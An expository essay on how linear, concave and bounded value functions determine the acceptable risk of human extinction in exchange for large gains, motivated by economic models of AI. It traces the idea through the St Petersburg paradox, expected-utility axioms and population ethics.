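# Linear and satiable values in gambles with humanity's survival

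## Gambles with humanity's survival and the shapes of value

In decision theory, a *gamble* is an option with several possible outcomes, each with a probability. The standard way to compare gambles is to give each outcome a number for how good it is, then rank the gambles by their *expected value*, the average of those numbers weighted by probability. The rule that assigns these numbers is a *value function*, which economists usually call a utility function.

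The shape of that function matters greatly when a gamble combines a very large prize with a chance that humanity dies out. Someone who counts every extra unit of good in full, however much good there already is, will accept a high risk of extinction for a big enough prize, while someone who thinks that value levels off will accept much less risk and may refuse to go past some fixed level whatever the prize. The arithmetic is the same whatever the source of the prize and the danger, but several economists have recently studied such gambles with advanced artificial intelligence in mind, since it could bring very fast growth and could also kill everyone. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks when society should press on with such a technology and when it should stop. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much extinction risk a benevolent planner would tolerate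 in exchange for faster growth.

### The basic gamble

Let the present world have size 1, where size stands for the quantity of good in it. One option keeps the world as it is. The other option yields a world of size k, unless, with probability r, humanity dies out, an outcome with value 0. If v is the value function, the gamble has an expected value of (1 − r) × v(k), and it is at least as good as the sure option when that figure is at least v(1). Solving for r gives the *acceptable risk*, the highest probability of extinction at which the gamble is still as good as staying put:

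acceptable risk = 1 − v(1)/v(k)

Jones derives the same expression for AI. In his model, a planner should adopt the technology if the actual risk is below a cutoff of one minus the ratio of social welfare without the technology to social welfare with it.

The formula can also be used to infer values from risks. If someone would accept at most a 10% risk for a doubled world, they value the doubled world at 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times the present one. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, define quantities of value this way. On their definition, an excellent future is more than twice as good as a lesser future if a 50–50 gamble between the excellent future and near-term extinction is better than a guarantee of the lesser one.

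The assumption that a tipping point exists follows from the continuity axiom, one of four axioms of expected utility theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). Under this axiom, if three options are ranked from best to worst, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Someone who thought extinction infinitely bad would reject the axiom, and would think no finite prize justified any risk of it.

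This comparison uses three value functions. The linear one is v(x) = x. The logarithmic one is v(x) = 6 + ln x, where the 6 is based on Jones's figure that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption per person. The bounded one is v(x) = x/(x + 0.25), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. The 0.25 is arbitrary, and the comparison is an illustration that doesn't assume any of the three is the correct measure of a world.

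| Value function | k = 2 | k = 100 | k = 1,000,000 | Limit as k grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: x | 50% | 99% | 99.9999% | 100% |
| Logarithmic: 6 + ln x | 10.4% | 43.4% | 69.7% | 100% |
| Bounded: x/(x + 0.25) | 10% | 19.8% | 20% | 20% |

For a doubling, the logarithmic and bounded functions give almost the same answer, so a person's reaction to a modest gamble is poor evidence about which of the two describes their values. For a millionfold increase, the two functions' answers are far apart because the bounded function has a ceiling. It gives the present world a value of 0.8, and v(k) stays below 1 however large k becomes, so v(1)/v(k) stays above 0.8 and the acceptable risk stays below 20%. In general, the acceptable risk is capped at the share of the ceiling that the present world lacks.

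The logarithmic function grows slowly but without bound, so the ratio v(1)/v(k) shrinks towards zero as k increases. On this function, any risk of extinction short of certainty is therefore acceptable if the prize is large enough, leaving aside whether a world of that size is physically possible. For a 90% risk to be acceptable, the function must reach a value of 60, which requires a world about 3 × 10²³ times the size of the present one. A 99% risk requires a factor of about 10²⁵⁸. On the linear function, factors of 10 and 100 are enough.

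### Linear, concave, bounded, satiable

In an *aggregative theory*, the value of an outcome is the sum of the values of its parts, such as the lives it contains. The best-known example is the total view in population ethics, on which the value of a population is the sum of the wellbeing in it. If an exact copy of present humanity came into existence on a distant planet, the value of the world would double on the total view, and a second copy would add the same amount again. Such a value function is *linear*, meaning that twice the quantity of good is always worth twice as much.

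On a *concave* value function, each extra unit adds less value than the one before. Both curved functions in the table are concave. So is the square root, on which a hundredfold world is ten times as good and the acceptable risk is 90%. We can therefore infer little from concavity alone about how much risk is acceptable for an enormous prize. The important property for such prizes is whether the function is *bounded*. A function is bounded above if there is a ceiling on how good an outcome can be, and bounded below if there is a floor on how bad it can be, and it can have either without the other.

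A ceiling on value may make no practical difference if it is high enough. If the 0.25 in the bounded function is replaced with a general number M, the function becomes v(x) = x/(x + M). A world of size M then has half the maximum value, and the cap on acceptable risk is M/(1 + M). When M is 0.25, the present world already has most of the possible value. If M is a billion instead, the present world has about a billionth of it, and the acceptable risk for a prize of k = 1,000,000 is 99.9999%, which matches the linear figure to four decimal places. The function is still bounded, but the cap on acceptable risk is now 99.9999999%. Moorhouse and MacAskill make the general point that a view with an extremely high bound is approximately linear in practice, and that a future civilisation could come near the bound only if it is low.

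*Satiable* values come near their ceiling with a modest quantity of good or resources. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) observe that very fast growth would let a society almost fully satisfy many values with diminishing returns, using a small fraction of its income. They estimate that 5% of world output could pay every person a basic income of $40,000 a year if the economy were 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, which would take about six doublings. Someone who wants everyone to live comfortably would get most of what they want from those six doublings and little more from the next sixty. They therefore have little reason to risk human survival to make a very rich world unimaginably rich.

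### The economists' family of curves

Economic models mostly use a single family of functions, which contains several of these shapes. It goes by the name of *CRRA utility*, for constant relative risk aversion. In the form that Jones uses, a person with consumption c has utility

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), if γ is not 1

u(c) = ū + ln c, if γ = 1

where ū is a constant and γ (gamma) sets the curvature. When consumption doubles, the worth of one further dollar falls by a factor of 2^γ. It halves if γ is 1 and drops to a quarter if γ is 2. If γ is 0, the function is a straight line.

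Utility has a ceiling only if γ exceeds 1. The exponent 1 − γ is then negative, so the term with c in it shrinks towards zero as consumption grows, and utility rises towards ū. With γ at 2, for example, utility is ū − 1/c. Jones interprets ū as the most utility per year that anyone could have, even with infinite consumption. Growiec and Prettner try values of 0.7, 1, 1.5 and 2 for γ, a range they judge comfortably covers the reasonable empirical estimates. They prefer a value above 1 because most of the estimates they cite for individuals are above 1.

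As consumption nears zero, CRRA utility falls without limit for every γ of 1 or more, including ln c (γ = 1) and −1/c (γ = 2). A CRRA function with γ above 1 therefore has an upper bound but no lower bound. With γ below 1, utility never falls below ū, and it grows without limit as consumption rises.

### Where extinction sits on the scale

The modeller has to assign extinction a value separately, rather than reading it off the curve at zero consumption, because a world with no people is different from a world of people who consume nothing. If extinction were valued at the zero-consumption point, then with γ at 1 or more it would be infinitely bad, and no prize would justify any risk of it.

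Jones sets the utility of death at zero and calls this a free normalisation, because adding the same constant to the utility of every outcome, including extinction, does not change how gambles rank. Once death is at zero, however, life must have positive utility for people to prefer it, and with γ above 1 the term in c is always negative, so the formula needs ū. Growiec and Prettner instead measure consumption as a multiple of subsistence, subtract 1 from the power of consumption in the formula so that utility is zero at subsistence, and assume that consumption never falls lower. With curvature of 2 their function is 1 − 1/C, so a person at ten times subsistence has 90% of the maximum utility.

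How much better the present world is than extinction is a substantive judgement, and no choice of units removes it. With extinction at zero and k at 100, the function 6 + ln x gave an acceptable risk of 43.4%. Changing the constant changes this figure but not the curvature of the function. If the constant is 1, so that present life is only slightly better than none, the acceptable risk rises to 82.2%. If it is 20, the acceptable risk falls to 18.7%.

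For a general zero point the formula is

acceptable risk = [v(k) − v(1)] / [v(k) − v(extinction)]

and it treats linear and bounded functions differently. Suppose someone puts extinction at −1 rather than 0, on the ground that the end of humanity is worse than the mere absence of the lives in question. On the linear function the acceptable risk for a doubling drops from 50% to 33%, but for a hundredfold world it hardly moves, from 99% to 98%. A large enough prize swamps any fixed badness of extinction. On the bounded function x/(x + 0.25) the same change cuts the cap from 20% to 10%, and no prize ever makes up for it. So people with satiable values have to think harder about how bad extinction is than people with linear values do, at least when the prize is huge.

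There is some reason to think many people would put extinction below zero in this sense. In Jones's model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person faces a 10% chance of dying either way. He notes that many people instinctively feel the two are not equivalent, and that this instinct could lead to more conservative cutoffs.

### Richer lives, longer lives, more lives

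"A world of size k" has so far left open what there is k times as much of. Value may level off in consumption per person, in the length of a life, or in the number of lives, and a theory can give different answers for each. Jones has a simple formula that keeps them apart. If N people are born each year, each lives for LE years and each has utility u(c) in every year of life, then steady-state welfare without discounting is

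W = (1 − δ) × N × LE × u(c)

where δ is the probability of extinction. Take γ = 2 and ū = 7, and set present consumption at 1, so that u(c) = 7 − 1/c and present life is again worth 6. Doubling everyone's consumption raises u from 6 to 6.5, which justifies a risk of 7.7%. Doubling the length of life, or the number of people born, doubles W and justifies a risk of 50%. With a factor of a million the contrast is starker: 14.3% for consumption, 99.9999% for the number of lives. The theory is bounded in consumption per person and linear in the number of lives, and there is nothing inconsistent in that.

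Much therefore depends on how people would use a windfall. Suppose a successful gamble multiplies humanity's resources by a million. If the population stays the same and everyone gets richer, welfare on this formula soon stops rising. If the resources instead support a million times as many people at today's standard of living, welfare rises a millionfold. Bounded utility in an economic model thus rules out a large gamble with extinction only if the prize is higher consumption per person.

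Value can also level off in the other two quantities. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider the possibility that a life's wellbeing grows less than proportionally with its length, so that a thousand-year life contains less than ten times the wellbeing of a hundred-year life. On the total view, many lives of moderate length would then be better, other things equal, than a few extremely long ones.

Growiec and Prettner use a family of social welfare functions in which population size enters as N^ν, with the exponent ν (nu) anywhere from 0 to 1. The number of people counts in full at ν = 1, which they call the Benthamite case, while only average utility matters at ν = 0, which they call the Millian case. In between, each additional person adds less value than the last, but total value has no upper limit. If ν is one half, doubling the population at the same standard of living makes the world about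 1.41 times as good, and the highest acceptable risk to humanity's survival for that gain is 29%. In the Millian case, no risk is acceptable for a larger population, because it adds no value.

### Curvature and attitude to risk

A person might turn down a 40% risk of extinction for a world twice the size even if they value the second half of that world as much as the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with two people who both prefer one cup of coffee for certain to a coin flip between no cups and two. One of them cannot tolerate more than a single cup. The other enjoys the second cup as much as the first but wants to be sure of getting something, and would give up that guarantee only for a very valuable upside. Although their reasons are very different, expected utility theory can represent their shared preference only by assigning both of them a concave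 utility function.

In the extinction gamble, the person who can drink only one cup corresponds to someone for whom value levels off. The other drinker corresponds to someone who counts every life in full but gives extra weight to the worst case. Risk-weighted theories of choice represent that extra weight separately from the value of outcomes. The distinction is easy to lose because some writers define value in terms of gambles. On Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition, both people have the same value function, since both would accept the same risks. Finding out whether a second Earth would be as great a good as the first therefore requires comparing the two Earths directly, without a gamble.

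A theorem that Matthew Rabin published in 2000, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, also gives a technical reason to doubt that curvature can account for all caution. It implies that if someone maximises expected utility and would reject, at every level of wealth, an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, they must also reject an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum at all. So if curvature is the whole explanation, mild caution about small bets implies a rather absurd cap on risk, of the same kind as the one in the table.

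The economic models share this difficulty. In a CRRA function, a single parameter, γ, sets how quickly the value of extra consumption falls, how strongly people prefer to smooth consumption over time, and how much risk they will accept. Growiec and Prettner concede that it is not obvious that a number estimated from individuals' economic behaviour should also determine humanity's willingness to risk extinction. They suggest that individuals may be more willing to risk their own deaths than humanity should be to risk extinction, because reproduction offsets individual deaths but cannot offset the death of everyone. If so, an estimate of γ from household data may accurately measure how people value money and still understate how cautious a planner should be about extinction.

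## 1713 to 1970: From the St Petersburg game to bounded utility

The idea that extra wealth is worth less to people the more they already have grew out of a puzzle about a game of chance. Nicolaus Bernoulli posed the puzzle to the French mathematician Pierre Rémond de Montmort in September 1713. *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (Bernoulli 2013) is a modern translation of his letters on the subject from 1713 to 1732. In the game, a player rolls a die until it shows a six. A six on the first roll pays one ducat, on the second two, on the third four, and the prize keeps doubling with each further roll. Nicolaus asked what the player's prospects were worth.

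Montmort replied that the problem was not difficult. Nicolaus then showed him that the usual method breaks down. Let x be the worth of the game before the first roll. One time in six the player wins a ducat, and five times in six they face the same game again with every prize doubled, which is worth 2x. So x = (1 + 5 × 2x)/6, which gives x = −1/4. But the game cannot have a negative value, because the player can only win. The equation fails because it treats x as a finite number, when the sum that x stands for is infinite.

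### An infinite expected payout

In 1728 the Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer replaced the die with a coin, which makes the arithmetic easier. This version is now known as the *St Petersburg game*, after the city whose academy later published a famous paper on it. The player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and wins 1 ducat if that happens on the first toss, 2 on the second, 4 on the third, 8 on the fourth and so on. The expected payout is the sum of each prize times its probability:

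1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 4 + 1/16 × 8 + … = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + …

The probability halves and the prize doubles with each further toss, so every term in the expected payout is half a ducat. The first 40 terms add up to 20 ducats and the first 2,000 to 1,000 ducats. Since there is no last term, the total passes every finite sum, although each prize is finite. Someone who ranked gambles by expected payout would therefore give up any fortune to play once.

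The game usually pays very little. Half of all plays pay one ducat, and the player wins more than 20 ducats only after five tails in a row, which has a probability of 1/32. Cramer and Nicolaus agreed that nobody with good sense would pay 20 ducats to play.

### Cramer's two answers

Cramer argued that mathematicians value money by its quantity, while sensible people value it by the use they can make of it. He first supposed that any amount above 2²⁴ ducats, or 16,777,216, was worth no more to him than 2²⁴. The first 24 terms of the sum are unchanged and add up to 12. The game goes past 24 tosses with probability 1/2²⁴, and any prize after that counts as 2²⁴ ducats, so the remaining terms add 1 and the game is worth 13 ducats.

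He did not think the cap was quite right, since 100 million ducats would give him more pleasure than 10 million, though not ten times as much. His alternative was to let the value of money grow with its square root, so that 40 million ducats give twice the pleasure of 10 million. The expected value is then

1/2 × √1 + 1/4 × √2 + 1/8 × √4 + 1/16 × √8 + …

Each term is about 0.71 times the one before, and the series sums to about 1.71. The game is therefore worth about 2.9 ducats, the amount whose square root is 1.71.

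Cramer's cap is a bounded value function, linear up to its ceiling, while his square root is concave and has no ceiling. Both give the game a modest price, so a person's reluctance to pay much for it does not show which kind of function they have.

Nicolaus was not satisfied with either answer. He thought people refuse to pay 20 ducats because they are nearly certain to lose money, and that they treat a very small chance of a fortune as no chance at all. On this account, we should ignore small probabilities rather than adjust the value of money. He conceded that he could not say how small a probability must be before we ignore it, since it would be odd to ignore a chance of 1 in 100 but count one of 1 in 99. Cramer replied that he could at least ask himself how much money would be enough for him, but could never fix the point at which a probability counts as zero.

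The two remedies have different consequences for gambles with extinction. On a linear value function, a 90% risk of extinction is acceptable for a 10% chance of a world more than ten times as good. A low enough ceiling on value makes this gamble unacceptable, but ignoring small probabilities does not, because a 10% chance of success is not small.

### Bernoulli's logarithm

Nicolaus also sent the problem to his cousin Daniel, who solved it independently of Cramer. Daniel's 1738 paper, translated into English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli 1954), begins with a poor man who finds a lottery ticket that pays either 20,000 ducats or nothing, with equal probability. Daniel thinks the poor man would do well to sell the ticket for 9,000 ducats, and a rich man would do well to buy it at that price. If so, the worth of a gamble must depend on who holds it.

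Bernoulli's hypothesis is that a small gain adds utility in proportion to its size and in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has. If x is wealth, y is utility and b is a constant, then

dy = b × dx/x

Adding up these small gains from an initial wealth of a gives y = b × ln(x/a). This is the logarithm, on which every doubling of wealth adds the same amount of utility. To a player who starts with a ducats, the St Petersburg game is worth

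(a + 1)^(1/2) × (a + 2)^(1/4) × (a + 4)^(1/8) × (a + 8)^(1/16) × … − a

This comes to exactly 2 ducats for a player who owns nothing, about 3 for one who owns 10 ducats, about 4 for one who owns 100, and about 6 for one who owns 1,000. Only an enormously rich player could sensibly pay 20.

The same function makes total ruin infinitely bad, because the logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. Suppose a man with 100 ducats has an even chance of winning a million or losing his stake. Bernoulli's formula allows him to stake up to 99.99 ducats, but no prize is large enough to justify staking all 100. Bernoulli counts the ability to earn a living as wealth, so only someone who starves to death has none. Read literally, his theory rules out any gamble that carries a chance of starving to death. The function 6 + ln x in the previous section avoids this result because it gives extinction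 a separate value.

Bernoulli justified the curve by arguing that a rich person already has most of what money can buy. This is plausible for one person's wealth, but it gives no direct reason to think the value of additional lives levels off, since a new person's needs are as pressing as anyone else's, however many people already exist.

### Menger's larger prizes

The logarithm and the square root give the game a finite price only because its prizes grow too slowly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, drawing on a 1934 paper by the mathematician Karl Menger, explains that we can restore the paradox by raising the prizes enough to make up for the declining utility of money. This works for any utility function with no upper limit, because for every number n there is some prize with a utility of at least 2ⁿ. If the game pays that prize when the first heads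 comes on toss n, each toss adds at least 1/2ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1 to the expected utility, and the sum is infinite again.

Logarithmic utility can be measured in doublings of the player's fortune. A gain of 2ⁿ units then requires a prize that multiplies the fortune by 2 raised to the power 2ⁿ.

| First heads on toss | Probability | Gain in utility | Fortune multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 4 |
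| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 16 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 256 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 16 | 65,536 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 32 | about 4.3 billion |
| 6 | 1/64 | 64 | about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

No economy could pay the sixth prize, but the same difficulty arises with prizes of anything the player values without limit. With a square-root utility function, much smaller prizes of 4ⁿ ducats are enough to produce it.

The recipe fails if utility has a ceiling. If no outcome has a utility above 1, then no gamble has an expected utility above 1, however many outcomes it has. The table of acceptable risks in the previous section shows the same difference between bounded and unbounded functions, because a large enough prize can make up for any loss of probability only if the function is unbounded.

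### Utility as a record of preferences

For Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli, utility was the pleasure or usefulness that a person gets from money. They simply assumed that a sensible person ranks gambles by its average. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern reversed this order in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the second edition of which (1947) contains their axioms. They began with a person's preferences between gambles and derived the utilities from them. In the form now standard, there are four axioms:

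- *Completeness*: of any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if they think B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, they think C at least as good as A.
- *Independence*: if they prefer B to A, they also prefer a chance of B to an equal chance of A when the rest of the gamble is the same.
- *Continuity*: if they prefer B to A and C to B, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to them as B.

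If someone's preferences satisfy these axioms, we can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. We set the utility of the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1. To find the utility of an outcome in between, we compare having it for certain with a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. Its utility is the probability of the best outcome at which the person is indifferent between the two. We inferred values from acceptable risks in the same way in the previous section. Someone who would accept at most a 43.4% risk of extinction for a hundredfold world gives the present world a utility of 0.566, on a scale with extinction at 0 and the hundredfold world at 1.

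Utility in this sense summarizes preferences but does not explain them. In *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, the decision theorist Peter Fishburn (1970) does not define preference in terms of anything more basic. A ceiling on utility therefore means only that the person will refuse some gambles however large the prize, which is different from what it meant for Cramer. The person's reason could be that of either coffee drinker in the previous section.

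Continuity rules out infinitely good outcomes as well as infinitely bad ones, since even the smallest chance of an infinitely good C would be preferable to B for certain. Utility can still be unbounded if the axioms cover only gambles with finitely many outcomes, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes from continuity that it must be bounded. For example, the linear function v(x) = x gives every world a finite value and satisfies all four axioms for such gambles, but has no upper bound.

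The conclusion does follow once the person must also rank the St Petersburg game. Suppose the prize on toss n is worth 2ⁿ in utility. A shortened game that pays nothing after toss N then has an expected utility of N. The full game is better than every shortened one, so even a one-in-a-million chance of playing it is better than any given outcome B, because we can choose N large enough to offset the factor of a million. No gamble between A and the full game is therefore exactly as good as B, and continuity fails.

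### Savage's axioms and the bound

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage went further than von Neumann and Morgenstern by deriving both a person's probabilities and their utilities from their preferences. In his theory a person chooses between *acts*, each of which assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. The person must be able to rank all such acts, including those with infinitely many different consequences. When he wrote the book, Savage believed that his axioms allowed unbounded utility. Fishburn reports that he and Savage discovered some years later that the axioms require utility to be bounded, and gives a proof that he describes as essentially Savage's.

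There are seven axioms, P1 to P7. P1 requires a complete and transitive ranking of acts. Under P2, a preference between two acts does not depend on states in which they have the same consequence. P3 keeps the ranking of consequences consistent from one choice to another, and P4 does the same for the ranking of events by likelihood. P5 rules out indifference between all consequences. Under P6, which has a role like that of continuity, a person who prefers one act to another can divide the states into finitely many events, each so unlikely that changing the consequence in any one of them, even to something terrible, would not reverse the preference.

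These six axioms are enough for expected utility over acts with finitely many consequences, and they don't force utility to be bounded. P7 extends the theory to all acts. Under P7, if a person prefers an act f to every consequence that another act g could have, then f is at least as good as g. Similarly, if every consequence of g is better than f, then g is at least as good as f. This sounds harmless, but it leads to a contradiction if utility has no upper limit:

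1. P6 supplies events with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If utility is unbounded, we can attach consequences to them with utilities of at least 2, 4, 8 and so on. Call the resulting act f. It is a St Petersburg game.
2. The person prefers f to any single consequence x. To see this, replace all of f's prizes above some level with a prize at that level. The reduced act has finitely many consequences, and if the level is high enough its expected utility is greater than that of x. By P7 the full act is at least as good as the reduced one, so it too is better than x.
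3. Let g be the same act as f, except that its first prize is better. By the same reasoning, the person prefers g to every single consequence.
4. The person now prefers f to everything that g could yield, so by P7 f is at least as good as g. They also prefer g to everything that f could yield, so g is at least as good as f. The two acts are equally good.
5. But g has a better prize than f on an event with probability 1/2 and the same prize everywhere else, so g must be better than f. This contradicts step 4.

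The same argument, applied to consequences that get worse and worse, shows that utility must also have a floor. Every CRRA function, linear or not, lacks a ceiling, a floor or both if consumption can take any positive value, so none of them satisfies Savage's axioms over that whole range. Growiec and Prettner's function 1 − 1/C avoids the problem because their subsistence minimum gives it a floor.

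### How high a ceiling

The theorem gives anyone who accepts Savage's axioms a reason to think their utility is bounded, but they cannot use it to work out how close the present world is to the ceiling. This distance matters because, as the previous section explained, a very high ceiling leaves the linear verdicts almost unchanged.

The price of the St Petersburg game is also a poor guide to the size of the cap. With a cap of 2ᵐ ducats, the game is worth m/2 + 1 ducats, so squaring Cramer's cap raises the price only from 13 ducats to 25. A person could be sure that 25 ducats is about right but very unsure whether their values level off at a thousand times the present world or a trillion times. An argument for satiable values therefore needs a premise about what is good as well as axioms about consistent choice.

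### Restricting the axioms instead

Someone who thinks that value has no limit can accept the proof and reject one of its premises. In *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, Peter Wakker (1993) drops completeness, the requirement that a person rank every conceivable act, and keeps Savage's other axioms. He argues that if utility is unbounded, some acts have infinite expected utility, and says he knows of no sensible way to rank all of them. His theory covers acts with infinitely many consequences, provided that their expected utility is finite, so that capping prizes at a high enough level changes the expectation by as little as we like. *Unbounded Expected Utility* (Fishburn 1975) had already given axioms that allow some gambles with infinitely many outcomes without implying that utility is bounded.

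This reply is strong where the gamble has only two outcomes, such as extinction and a world a hundred times the present size. A person with linear values can rank all such gambles by expected value, satisfy all the axioms that apply, and accept a 99% risk of extinction. Anyone who thinks this is a mistake needs an argument other than Savage's theorem.

The restricted theory is harder to defend if real choices can have infinite expected value. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought they could not, since anyone who offers the St Petersburg game is pretending to have an indefinitely large bank. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also reports Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson's reply that if a person gives the offer any probability above zero of being genuine, the expected utility of accepting is infinite, because even a small fraction of an infinite quantity is infinite.

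Uncertainty about how large the future could be creates the same problem, without needing a bank to pay the winnings. If the possible sizes of the future are 2, 4, 8 and so on, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the expected value on a linear value function is infinite. If the probabilities instead start at 2/3 and fall by a factor of three at each step, the expected value is only 4. A defender of linear value who relies on the restricted axioms must therefore hold that the probabilities of very unlikely and very large futures fall faster than their sizes grow.

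There is also a dispute over whether a ceiling is the right remedy. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, point out that the St Petersburg game is worth more than any prize it could pay, so no sure outcome could be equal in value to it. They argue that preferences with this feature can lead a person into sure losses, but that bounded utility is only one way to avoid them. A person could, for example, consider a trip to the aquarium infinitely better than a trip to the park, so that any increase in the chance of the aquarium outweighs any chance of the park. These preferences violate continuity, and ordinary numbers cannot represent them. But if staying at home is the only other outcome, no sequence of gambles can keep doubling in value, so a St Petersburg game cannot arise.

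## 1983 to 1989: Does an extra life count for less when there are already many?

Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli asked how much another ducat is worth to someone who already has plenty. In the 1980s several philosophers and economists similarly asked whether another good life adds less to the world when billions of people already exist. The answer matters for gambles with extinction because a very large prize may consist mostly of additional people.

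### The total view as a sum

Let u₁ be the lifetime wellbeing of the first person, u₂ that of the second and so on, with 0 for a life that is neither worth living nor worth ending. On the total view, the value of a world in which n people ever live is

V = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ

If everyone has the same wellbeing u, then V = n × u, which is linear in the number of people. As in Jones's formula, a ceiling on how good each life can be does not change this. If no life's wellbeing can exceed 100, a trillion lives at 100 are still worth a hundred times as much as ten billion such lives. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, add that giving priority to the badly off, or valuing equality as well as wellbeing, does not automatically bound value either.

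### The repugnant conclusion

The best-known objection to the total view comes from Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*. He compares a population A of ten billion people whose lives are very good to a population Z of people whose lives are barely worth living. If each life in A has a wellbeing of 100 and each life in Z a wellbeing of 0.1, Z has the greater total once it has more than ten trillion members, and is therefore the better world on the total view. Parfit calls this the *repugnant conclusion* and finds it very hard to accept.

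He concedes that nobody could face a choice between A and Z, since no finite stock of resources would produce its greatest sum of happiness by supporting so many poor lives. But he thinks the comparison is a fair test of a principle, because we know roughly what a life barely worth living would be like and only have to imagine a great many such lives.

One way to avoid the conclusion is to rank worlds by average wellbeing, but this view has trouble with small populations. Sider (1991) illustrates the problem with Adam and Eve in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?* If they are alone in the world with a wellbeing of 100 each, the average view implies that it would be wrong for them to create a hundred people with a wellbeing of 99 each, because the average would fall to about 99. Yet it seems that the number of people ought to count for something, at least when there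 are few.

### Hurka, Ng and a falling weight

Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, proposed a compromise, on which population increases have more value when the population is small. Sider reports his analogy with endangered species: we go to great lengths to save the last few members of a species, and much less far for a member of a common one. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng developed a fully specified theory of the same kind, *number-dampened utilitarianism*. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2022), in *Revisiting variable-value population principles*, date it to 1986 and write it as

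V = f(n) × average wellbeing

where f is a function that never falls as the population grows. If f(n) = n, this is the total view, and if f is constant, it is the average view. Hurka's principles have the same form when everyone is equally well off.

The theory avoids the repugnant conclusion only if f is bounded. In the first of two series Parfit gives, successive lives have weights of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the total never reaches 2. In the second, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which also shrink towards zero, but their sum eventually exceeds any finite number. If f is the sum of the second series, ten billion people at a wellbeing of 100 have a value of about 2,360, and a population at a wellbeing of 1 still exceeds that value if it has about 10¹⁰²⁵ members.

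A convenient bounded choice is f(n) = n × M/(n + M), the first section's bounded function on a different scale. Each life counts almost in full when n is far below M, but once n is far above M, f(n) is close to M and only average wellbeing matters. With M at ten billion, the value of population A is 500 billion, and lives at a wellbeing of 0.1 can never total more than one billion.

Parfit discusses a similar view, on which the value of quantity has an upper limit that is higher when the quality of life is higher. He thinks most people who hold it would say that the world's several billion people had already brought that value close enough to its limit for practical purposes. He therefore uses a simpler version, the *Limited Quantity View*, on which more happiness makes a period of history better only until the total reaches a fixed limit. In his examples, ten billion people with good lives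 are enough to reach it.

### Ten billion lives or a chance of a trillion

Suppose one option guarantees ten billion good lives, and the other yields a trillion equally good lives unless humanity dies out first. If we count only these future people and assign extinction a value of zero, average wellbeing cancels out, and the highest acceptable risk of extinction is 1 − f(10 billion)/f(1 trillion). The table gives f in units of a billion lives counted at full weight.

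| Theory | Ten billion lives | A trillion lives | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 10 | 1,000 | 99% |
| Dampened, M = 100 billion | 9.1 | 90.9 | 90% |
| Dampened, M = 10 billion | 5 | 9.9 | 49.5% |
| Dampened, M = 1 billion | 0.91 | 0.999 | 9% |

On the Limited Quantity View, with the limit at ten billion people and everyone alive in the same period, no risk is acceptable, because the extra people add no value. With weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the highest acceptable risk is 16.3%. The sum of these weights has no ceiling, yet for this prize it allows less risk than two of the three bounded functions in the table. So whether a view avoids the repugnant conclusion depends on whether f has a ceiling, while the risk it allows for a trillion lives depends on how much f rises between ten billion and a trillion.

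### Ancient Egypt and distant planets

On the total view, the value of a new life does not depend on how many other people there are or how well they live. Philosophers call this property *separability*. The main objection to theories that give extra lives less weight as the population grows is that they lack it.

Parfit raised a version of the objection against the average view. If the ancient Egyptians had very good lives, a child born today is more likely to lower the average over all of history, so having the child is more likely to be bad. But, he argues, research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to whether we should have children. Hudson (1987), in *The diminishing marginal value of happy people*, made a similar argument against Hurka's compromise. In the version that Sider reports, someone creates a hermit who has a life worth living and never meets anyone, and the compromise implies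 that whether this was right depends on how well the Egyptians lived.

The function above shows how this happens. It can be written as V = M × S/(n + M), where S is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, so a new person makes the world better only if their wellbeing is greater than S/(n + M). Suppose that M is ten billion, that ten billion people live now, each with a wellbeing of 100, and that 100 billion people lived before them. If those earlier people each had a wellbeing of 10, the threshold is about 17, and a hermit with a wellbeing of 40 makes the world better. If they each had a wellbeing of 100, the threshold is about 92, and the same hermit makes the world worse.

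Counting past people also changes the acceptable risk in the gamble. With M at ten billion and nobody in the past, it was 49.5%. If we count 100 billion earlier people who were as well off as the future ones, it rises to 90.8%, and it approaches the total view's 99% as this background population grows. A planner who held this theory would therefore need to know how many people lived in the past and how well off they were, and perhaps whether there is life elsewhere in the universe, before deciding how much risk humanity should run.

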